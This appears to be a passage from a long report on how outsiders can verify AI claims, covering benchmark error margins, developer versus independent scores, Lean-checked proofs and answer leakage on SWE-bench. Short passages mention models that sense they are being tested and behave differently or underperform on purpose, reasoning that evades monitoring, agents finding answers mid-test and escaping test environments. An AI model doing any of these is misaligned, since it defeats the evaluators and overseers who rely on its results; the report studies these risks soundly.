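The usual 95% range extends about twice that far on either side, so the model's success rate on the whole pool is probably between 76.5% and 83.5%. If two models took separate tests of this size, their scores would need to differ by about 5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The required gap is usually smaller if both models attempt the same tasks, because an unusually hard selection lowers both scores. The group would need about 6,100 tasks to shrink the range to plus or minus 1 point.

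The formula only accounts for chance in which tasks are on the test. It doesn't account for a poor harness or leaked answers, each of which shifts the score in one direction no matter how many tasks there are.

Many prominent tests have far fewer than 500 tasks. The hardest part of FrontierMath has 43 problems, two of which are public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Each of the other 41 is worth 2.4 percentage points, so a few problems can change a score noticeably. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI kept changing the figures in its GPT-6 Astra launch announcement, and that Fable 5.1's score on these problems went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Those scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 problems out of 41, so the initial drop of almost 10 points was a difference of four problems.

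OpenAI also changed Astra's published hallucination rate (how often it made things up on an internal test) from 4.2% to 2%, then changed it back. It told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version and set-up. But Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that OpenAI's technical document didn't give the number of items in the hallucination test. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate even the standard error.

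### Developers' scores against outside scores

The table compares scores for the same model, or at least the same model name, on the same benchmark.

| Model and test | Developer's score | Outside score | Likely reason for any gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), GPQA Diamond | 65% | 55% (Epoch AI) | Different settings, not identified |
| o3, FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% (Candid.Technology) | Different version; more computing power |
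| GPT-5, GPQA Diamond | 85.7% | 84.5% (Epoch AI) | Within the margin of error |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPQA Diamond | 86.4% | 84.8% (Epoch AI) | Within the margin of error |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3, settings like OpenAI's | 99.9% | 99.9% (ARC Prize) | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 99.9% | 62.7% (ARC Prize) | Different harness |

The rows for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from Epoch AI's comparison of eight models from eight companies, released in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between its scores and the developers' figures for any of them, and concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

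That is good evidence against large exaggerations, but the comparison could easily miss small ones. Epoch's standard errors of 2 to 3 points mostly reflect luck in which 198 questions are on the test. The developers used the same questions, so this luck affected both scores in much the same way, and the uncertainty about the gap between them is smaller. Seven of the eight figures came from the developers. Six of those seven were higher than Epoch's, and the average excess across all seven was about 1 point. Companies may choose slightly favourable settings, but an extra point would hardly change anyone's view of what the models can do.

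The o3 case was much worse. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, when the next best model solved 2%. After the company released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, took the gap as a reason to scrutinise AI benchmarks more closely. OpenAI's research chief had said at the announcement that the result used "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did far more calculation per problem than usual. The released model was also a different version from the one announced in December.

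Another outside test suggests that the December model was stronger than the released one. ARC Prize tested the preview version privately on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the preview scored 76% at an estimated cost of $200 per puzzle and 88% at $20,000, while a released version scored 53%. OpenAI therefore probably reported a real result for a system that its customers could not buy.

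Several companies have since reached similar results with their own models. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* showed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Because each company built its own system, this is closer to replication in physics than another test of OpenAI's model would be. The test is still hard for some new models, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 5.8% in October. The three leading models could still share a flaw, for example if all three companies had trained them heavily on similar games.

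### Different settings and failed replications

Sometimes outsiders get a lower score at first, then reach the claimed score when they test under the developer's conditions. In that case the claim was true under those conditions, though the headline may have made it sound broader. If they still can't reach the score under those conditions, the replication has failed.

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much test conditions can affect results. In this test, a model plays simple games without instructions and has to work out the rules. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the standard harness was holding back the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8%. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move,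 so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

OpenAI changed two settings, so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Supporters of cold fusion similarly complained that failed replications had not followed the proper method. But OpenAI could name the two settings, and anyone could try them. ARC Prize tested Astra with similar settings and got 99.9%, compared with 62.7% with its standard harness. It now publishes both kinds of score.

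Most of the difference between Sol and Astra must come from the models. With much the same harness settings, Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games, which are somewhat harder than the private ones. Those settings help a model remember what it has worked out, but they do not solve the games. The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore overstates the harness's role.

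OpenAI's presentation was still misleading. Its launch table listed Astra's 99.9%, from the more generous harness, next to Sol's 7.8%, from the standard one. OpenAI disclosed Astra's harness in a footnote but didn't mention that Sol's score came from a different one. With the standard harness for both, Astra still leads by a wide margin, 62.7% to 7.8%.

By this standard, the o3 disagreement wasn't really a failed replication, because Epoch never had access to the December system. The gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is harder to classify. Epoch attributes it to different settings but could not find out which ones mattered, because companies often don't report the settings they use. Reflection 70B is the closest to a clear failed replication.

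### Are rankings more reliable than scores?

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has called benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He accepts most criticisms of them, including that researchers tailor their models to the tests and that scores give a distorted picture of ability. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes him as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. Benchmarks have still driven progress for decades, and Hardt wants to explain how such poor measures could do that.

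Hardt argues that a benchmark can rank models correctly even if the scores are wrong. The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used in the 2010s to compare image-recognition programs. A program's accuracy on ImageNet often didn't carry over to other collections, but programs that did better on ImageNet usually did better elsewhere too. Researchers also built ImageNot, a deliberately different collection of messy images from the web. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

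Hardt thinks this works less well for language models. All the ImageNet programs learned from the same pictures, whereas each company trains its language models on its own, mostly secret, collection of text. A weaker model may rank higher because its training happened to include more material like the test. In overall rankings that combine many tests, adding a few weak models can also change the order of the leaders.

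The scores in OpenAI's Astra announcement support this doubt. On a programming test called DeepSWE, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which the announcement also lists under coding, Gemini scored only 19.1% to Claude's 55.8%. A buyer couldn't tell from either result which model is better at programming in general.

One remedy is to give every model the same practice before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) did this with two sets of mathematics questions, GSM8K and MathQA. The models' rankings on the two sets differed considerably before practice and were much more consistent afterward. Outsiders can do this only with models they can train further, which rules out most of the leading ones.

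Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that combining many separate measurements should give a better estimate of an ability than any single benchmark. This works only to the extent that the tests have different faults. For example, if every mathematics benchmark has leaked into the training text, averaging the scores will not remove the error.

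Rankings are more trustworthy when the gap is large. Astra beats Sol on every test for which OpenAI lists both models, but OpenAI chose those tests, and on the outside Intelligence Index the gap was only 0.3 points (61.2 to 60.9). Even a perfect ranking would not resolve much of the sceptic's doubt, because the best of several models could still be bad at the task. To show that a model can do something useful, a tester needs an absolute standard, such as whether its code passes the checks or how well people do on the same task.

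### What outsiders cannot test freely

Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and outsiders can test these unreleased models only by invitation. The company decides who gets access, what they see and how much they may publish. METR (2026) explains in its review that Anthropic gave it the full text of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, including passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. METR could therefore comment on unpublished evidence, but its readers could not check those comments.

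Access is especially important for claims that AI is speeding up AI research, because most of the evidence is inside the companies. A February 2026 Anthropic report on this subject relied heavily on private tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey. Anthropic shared only some of this material with METR, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was small and its questions were too crude.

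METR tries to mark which of its conclusions rely on non-public evidence, so readers know which ones they must take on trust. Even when readers can't check the evidence, an outside judgement is better evidence than the company's word alone.

Even when testers have full access, a model may infer that it is being tested and behave differently. The physics cases did not have this problem, since a flake of LK-99 has the same resistance whoever measures it. Testers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that told the model to evade monitoring.

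A model's suspicion that it is being tested would undermine some results much more than others. A model can't solve a hard mathematics problem just by suspecting a test, though it might do worse on purpose and so score below its ability. But a model might avoid deception or sabotage during a test and behave differently in ordinary use, so good behaviour under test is weaker evidence of ordinary behaviour than a correct answer is of ability.

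The AI claims that are still hard for outsiders to check, as Dias's were when samples were scarce, are therefore those about unreleased models, faster research inside companies, and results on private tests. OpenAI labels four of the six rows in the alignment table of its Astra announcement as internal benchmarks. Outsiders can use Astra, but they can't repeat those tests without the questions and scoring rules.

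A company's claims about an unreleased model can become easier to check once the model is on sale. Outsiders had to wait until four months after o3's announcement to test it, but the version they got was different from the one announced.

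## Which AI results can outsiders check for themselves?

Outsiders can check some AI results without access to the system that produced them. If an answer is hard to find but easy to check, they need only the answer itself. Filling in a sudoku may take an hour, for example, but anyone can confirm a finished grid in a minute or two. During 2026, AI systems produced several such answers to questions that specialists had failed to settle for decades.

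### Answers that are quick to check

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian is a quantity calculated from such a rule. If it is non-zero at a point, different inputs near that point give different outputs. The conjecture was that if the Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere, different inputs always give different outputs, however far apart they are.

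By July 2026, Anthropic's model Fable had helped find a rule that breaks the conjecture for lists of three numbers. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes the rule out in full. It turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The Jacobian of this rule is −2 everywhere, which free algebra software can confirm. Yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). A patient reader can check this with pen and paper. For (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The three outputs are then:

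- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Finding the rule was much harder. The Jacobian of a typical rule of this size could have 1,329 terms that vary with x, y and z, and here they all cancel out. Each of the three formulas has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so Tao thinks a brute-force search was highly unlikely to succeed. The counterexample also settles the question for longer lists, but the question is still open for lists of two numbers.

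In October 2026 Claude solved a historical puzzle about encryption, and outsiders could check its answer just as directly. The US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves in 2000, which computers use to secure much of the internet. Each curve depends on a seed, a 20-byte number. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected that it had picked them to give the curves a secret weakness. The best available story was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds by scrambling a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

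The NIST elliptic curve seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. An outsider can check this by entering the right times into the same generator and seeing whether it produces the published seeds. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) describes writing a separate version of the program for this check. A chance match is almost impossible because two years contain about 63 million seconds and there are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds.

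Valsorda had offered a bounty for the answer in 2023. Robinson (2026) reports in *A Good Day for Cryptography* that Anthropic's team gave the $36,864 prize to a non-profit that runs internet security services. The method yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the NSA left the others out. Still, discarding about half the candidates would give an agency little opportunity to search for a rare weakness.

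### How a proof checker works

Specialists traditionally check mathematical proofs by reading them, because most proofs can't be checked with a few lines of arithmetic. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that, for points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. An OpenAI model disproved this claim, known as the unit distance conjecture, in May 2026, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof. That is a thorough check by the standards of the field, but few people are qualified to make it, and they can miss mistakes.

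A *formal proof* lets a computer do the checking. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes it as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Most of the 2026 proofs use Lean, a free program that the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. A proof in Lean goes through four steps:

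1. Someone writes the statement in Lean's language. They can use definitions from Mathlib, a shared library to which more than 700 people have contributed.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof, which may include shortcuts such as an instruction to simplify an expression.
3. Lean expands the shortcuts until every step follows from a definition, an axiom (a basic assumption) or an earlier result.
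4. A small program called the kernel compares each step with a fixed set of rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks one.

To prove that two even numbers add up to an even number, we can write them as 2k and 2m. Their sum is 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), which is even. Most people would accept this proof as complete, but Lean also needs the rule that allows the 2 to move outside the bracket. Mathlib contains that rule and its proof.

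The kernel checks everything, so the author's honesty and competence don't matter. An AI system can make thousands of wrong guesses, but only a proof without gaps will pass.

Formal proofs used to be slow to write. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had proved in the 1990s. According to Hales, the project generated 13 million lines in 11 days.

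### What outsiders must still trust

A formal statement may not mean what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's faulty version leaves out the condition that the numbers are positive. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so that version is false.

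The code may also prove less than the paper claims. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code left out the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, though a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so. Three of the papers without Lean code have since needed retracting because of a sign error.

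Some statements are so complicated that few people can judge them. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena does not report anyone claiming to have checked them all carefully.

An author can also cheat by adding a convenient axiom. *Palomar* (Tao, 2026), which announces a public registry of Lean proofs, includes this among the things a reader has to rule out. Lean can list every axiom a theorem uses, so an added one is easy to catch.

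A bug in the kernel is harder to catch. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about a simple sequence of numbers. The kernel accepted it because of a programming mistake. It also passed nanoda, a checker written by someone else in a different programming language. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the two programs had unrelated bugs and the false proof exploited both. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, but Kumar's test used a version from the previous week.

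In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2026) said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. A second checker therefore helps, but it can also miss errors.

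Lean's developers responded with a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false statement. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and de Moura (2026) concedes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that bugs could remain in the software that turns con-leche into a working program. Because Claude wrote con-leche, under close supervision from the programmer Joachim Breitner, outsiders may doubt its verdicts on Claude's own proofs. They can compare those verdicts with the results of checkers that Claude did not write, and Lean's official kernel has checked the proof of con-leche's reliability. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

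Finally, a formal proof does not show that the paper published with it is correct. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", or produce infinite speeds, when an outside force acts on the fluid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the written proof and the formal proof in Lean do not correspond. The paper could therefore contain mistakes that Lean did not check, which matters to anyone who wants to learn from it. Such mistakes would not invalidate the theorem, because it rests on the Lean proof.

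### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is the best-known problem in number theory. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The hypothesis is that all the zeros, except those at the negative even numbers, have a real part of exactly 1/2.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof worked out with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no conventional paper. Andrew Sutherland (2026) at MIT reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the whole proof compiled the same day and that several checkers accepted it.

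The next day, volunteers who maintain Lean and its library certified the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file. Their tests covered the main ways in which a formal proof can mislead:

| Possible fault | What the outsiders did |
|---|---|
| The statement is wrong | Used two tools to confirm that it matches Mathlib's own version, which experts had vetted |
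| The proof uses a hidden assumption | Listed its axioms and found only Lean's three standard ones |
| The kernel has a bug | Ran several other checkers, including con-leche |
| The files contain malicious code | Checked an exported copy that cannot run as a program |

Anthropic had no say in the statement's wording. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal version more than a year earlier.

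Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reported on 21 November, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that the proof had passed a separate set of checks. These checks also covered the generalized hypothesis, which extends Riemann's claim to a family of related functions. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, making it more than 200 times shorter. Rubinstein's team checked that version by the next day, and six different proof-checking kernels accepted it.

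Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so the checks were not fully independent. But the checkers, not Claude Code, determined the results, and both mathematicians published what others need to repeat the work. Sutherland's fastest check took under four minutes on a large server with about 50 gigabytes of memory.

Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they don't yet have a readable account of why. Rubinstein's draft guide, written with three AI systems, is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen intermediate claims it doesn't prove.

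### How this compares with repeating an experiment

Supporters of cold fusion could blame a failed replication on some difference in the apparatus. Someone checking a formal proof, however, examines the same proof the author produced. If the proof fails, the proof assistant Lean shows which step failed, and anyone can inspect that step. The result doesn't depend on luck or on the skill of the person checking.

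A proof checker also gives far fewer false positives. In the invented example from earlier, a laboratory test wrongly reported an effect 10% of the time, so twenty laboratories testing a non-existent effect would produce about two positive results. If they published only those, they would mislead readers. By contrast, a thousand failed attempts at a proof do not make the successful one less valid.

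A formal proof gives certainty only about what follows from its axioms, so no proof could have settled whether Fleischmann and Pons's cells gave off excess heat.

### Why memorisation cannot explain these results

Leaked answers can explain a high benchmark score, but they can't explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Jacobian counterexample or the unit distance disproof, because there were no existing solutions for Claude to memorise. The NIST seeds are a similar case, since even the people who made them no longer remembered how.

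The systems drew on a great deal of human writing. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), a newsletter on AI in science, cites a number theorist as saying that the argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But human mathematicians also build on published work, and nobody calls their new proofs memorised for that reason.

The proofs can't be a parlor trick in Bender's sense either, since fluent writing has no effect on Lean's kernel.

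### Guidance, credit and unpublished failures

A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but not who found the proof. The certification of the Riemann proof doesn't mention Claude. AI must have written most of the code, since 17 million lines would have taken people about 680 work-years at the pace of the Kepler project. It is much harder to tell where the ideas came from. Alpöge describes choosing the general approach and then watching Claude pull far ahead near the end. Outsiders have to trust that account, as well as Anthropic's statement that Claude solved the seed puzzle in under half an hour.

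The Riemann proof is evidence of what a leading specialist can do with Claude, but it shows less about what Claude can do alone. As Torres notes, Quanta Magazine contrasted the months of expert work Alpöge put into the proof with the results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. OpenAI's results are better evidence of what a model can do with little help, at least where the Lean code covers the main theorem.

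Credit for the Navier–Stokes proof is in dispute. Live Science reported in September 2026 that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of adopting the proof's method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the system deserves less credit for originality, but it still had to turn the method into a complete proof.

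Companies also rarely say how many problems their systems tried and failed to solve. This omission doesn't cast doubt on the proofs that passed, but it prevents outsiders from calculating a success rate. A list of 300 proofs could come from a system that tried 400 open problems or one that tried 100,000.

The biggest reservation is that mathematics is unusually easy to check. Lean checks each attempt immediately, so an AI system can keep trying until one is valid. Lawyers and managers get no such immediate check, and may not learn for years whether a decision was right. Success in mathematics is therefore strong evidence that AI can reason through long, unfamiliar problems when mistakes are easy to detect, but weaker evidence about work in which mistakes go unnoticed.

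### Models that anyone can download

A proof lets outsiders check a single answer. To find out how reliably a model solves new problems, they have to run it themselves. Some developers make this possible by publishing the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Anyone can download these and run the model without the developer's permission. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, which is too much for most laptops but manageable for a university group.

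Downloading a model's weights solves several problems for outside testers. The developer can't quietly replace the model, and testers can compare files to confirm they all have the same version. They can keep private test questions on their own computers. Researchers can also give rival models the same extra training before a test.

Developers who publish a model's weights usually don't publish its training text, so outsiders often can't tell whether that text contained the test answers. Outsiders can't download the most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2.

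## How far do leaked answers and faulty tests distort AI scores?

Leaked answers have inflated some AI scores. On SWE-bench Verified, the best-known programming benchmark, the top scores are now higher than a model could easily reach without inside knowledge of the answers. But when researchers have measured the inflation for capable models, they have mostly found less than about 16 percentage points, far less than those models have gained on several tests.

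Such leaks are usually called *contamination*, meaning that the model gets information about a test's answers other than by using the ability being tested.

### The sceptic's case

The argument goes like this:

1. Developers train language models on much of the web.
2. Many benchmarks are on the web too, along with their answers and people's discussions of them.
3. A model that has seen an answer can give it without being able to work it out.
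4. Outsiders can't inspect the training text of the leading models, and a model's behaviour doesn't reliably reveal what was in it.
5. A high score is therefore weak evidence of ability.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, treat a leaked benchmark as an extreme case of a wider problem with language models. They had already argued in a book that human-level artificial intelligence is mathematically impossible, because people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that no mathematical model can capture. A language model learns from past examples, and the theory behind this kind of learning gives reason to expect good results only on new examples of the same kind. In a leaked benchmark, the "new" examples are ones the model has already seen.

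Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, which found no method that consistently detects contamination. They also cite an experiment in which Deng and colleagues hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and found that some commercial models could fill it in. A person who knows the subject can work out the right answer but not the exact wording of a wrong one, so the models had probably seen the questions before. Landgrebe and Smith add Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people turn it into a target.

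The paper's conclusion is more modest than its title. The paper accepts that a compromised benchmark can't establish that a model has an ability, but doesn't show that the ability is absent either. It also acknowledges that models still make measurable progress on tests that resist contamination, and it calls language models very effective at programming if people carefully review the output.

### Five routes for a leak

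A common precaution is a *held-out test*, whose questions are kept private so that developers can't train models on them. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) argues that this blocks only one of five routes to contamination.

| Route | Example | What would block it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The training text includes a public test and its answers | Keeping the questions private |
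| Derivative | The questions are private, but their author based them on published medical case reports that are in the training text | Questions that require combining several sources |
| Temporal | A question calls for predicting which gene causes a disease, but the training text includes the later discovery | Questions that nobody could answer when training ended |
| Distributional | New word problems follow such a familiar pattern that the model can skip the reasoning, and it fails when the names or numbers change | Varying the questions and reporting the difference in scores |
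| Acquired | During the test, an agent finds the answer in the project's files or on the web | Removing the answers, blocking internet access and reading the agent's logs |

Keeping test questions private doesn't help with the case reports or the gene discovery, because both were public. It also doesn't stop a model from relying on familiar patterns, since a new question can closely resemble thousands of old ones. An agent can also find the answer during the test, even if it never saw it in training.

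Whether a model can acquire answers during a test also depends on how the tester runs it, so benchmark designers can't rule this out in advance. According to its *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human solution. Isolation can still fail, since models have broken out of their test environments.

The derivative route is the hardest to judge. A doctor who learns from relevant case reports is not cheating. Angulo and colleagues therefore count earlier exposure as contamination only if it lets the model get the score without the ability the tester claims to measure. By that standard, the same score could be good evidence of medical knowledge but poor evidence of medical reasoning.

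Few publications give readers enough information to judge how far leaks distort scores. Angulo and colleagues examined 38 documents, including developers' reports on their own models, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. None addressed all five routes, and only 5% fully described their precautions against direct leaks. The two people who classified the documents often disagreed, so these figures are rough.

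### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 public software projects written in Python. In each case a user had reported a problem, and a programmer had fixed it and written tests for the fix. The AI model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own solution.

The model must then pass every test in two hidden sets. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass if the model has solved the problem. Tests in the second set already pass and should still pass afterwards, to check that the model hasn't broken anything else.

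The original SWE-bench came out in 2023 with 2,294 tasks, many of them unclear or unfair. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to each task, and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Developers soon began quoting their scores on it when they launched models.

### What OpenAI found in February 2026

In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. It had audited 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks:

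- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the original programmer had fixed three faults at once and the tests check all three.
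- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, though people sometimes quote it for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. That is still well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI estimated earlier, and there may be more faults among the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit.

OpenAI also looked for leaks. It had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 rounds about each task. All three could recite details of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini reproduced the exact change to the code from only the task's identification number, and Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 solutions each model could recite, so the experiment shows that answers leaked but not how much the leaks raised the scores.

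*The SWE-Bench Illusion* tested whether models could name the file containing a fault from the problem report alone. The best result was 76% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 53% on projects outside the benchmark. Reports often contain clues, so a model can score 53% without a leak. The extra 23 points seem more likely to come from memory, although the benchmark's reports may also contain better clues.

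Some tasks included their own answers. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual check by Aleithan and colleagues, who found that about a third of successful solutions were already given in the problem report or its comments.

### What do scores above 84% show?

If a model can't pass the 82 faulty tasks but solves all the others, its score will be:

(500 − 82) ÷ 500 = 418 ÷ 500 = 83.6%

So a model with no inside knowledge should score no higher than about 84%. In February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, just below that limit. By September, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed 17 results above it. The highest was 97%, by Claude Opus 5, which passed 485 of the 500 tasks. At least 67 of those must be among the 82 faulty tasks, because there are only 418 others.

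Memory is probably part of the explanation. OpenAI first suspected a leak when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them involved Django, a toolkit for building websites, and its tests required a setting called "edit_only" that wasn't in the task description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a setting with that name around version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's public release notes without ever seeing SWE-bench, so keeping the benchmark private would not have prevented the problem.

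The explanation may be more innocent. OpenAI described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so some may be solvable. A good programmer who knows a project's naming conventions can sometimes guess what its maintainers would call a new function. The reviewers may also have been too strict about some tasks.

The rest of the score could still be valid even if Claude Opus 5 passed all 82 faulty tasks from memory. It would then have solved 403 of the other 418 tasks, or 96%. Some of those solutions could also have come from memory, but we can't tell how many from the total.

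Another possible sign that a model remembers solutions is that it does as well on hard tasks as on easy ones, because scores normally fall as tasks get harder. Vals AI groups the tasks by how long they would take a person. GPT-5.2 solved 89% of those that take under 15 minutes but only 38% of those that take one to four hours. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newer model, solved 97% of the short tasks and 100% of the longer ones. This isn't conclusive, because a model that is good enough at programming could also solve nearly all the tasks without remembering the solutions.

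*BenchChecker* (2026) supports the suspicion with results from older models. It removed tasks it had identified as contaminated and recalculated the ten best scores on SWE-bench Verified. The scores fell by up to 11.8% of their original value, enough to lower a score of 75% to about 66%. On tasks that take one to four hours, all ten fell by more than 20%.

Above 84%, a higher score may only mean that a model has more information about the hidden tests. Scores of 97% and 88% therefore don't show that the higher-scoring model is the better programmer. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because so many score near the maximum.

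### SWE-bench Pro

In February OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks from public and private projects. The company had found fewer leaks in it, and no model could recite a complete solution. SWE-bench Pro came out in 2025, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI later audited this benchmark as well and stopped recommending it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents reviewed the tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and identified 200 broken ones. Software engineers, with five assigned to each task, identified 249.

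Some of these faults make the benchmark easier. The hidden tests can be so lax that an incomplete solution passes, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, or about 69. That leaves 180 broken tasks that would tend to fail a correct solution, and a ceiling of:

(731 − 180) ÷ 731 = 551 ÷ 731 ≈ 75%

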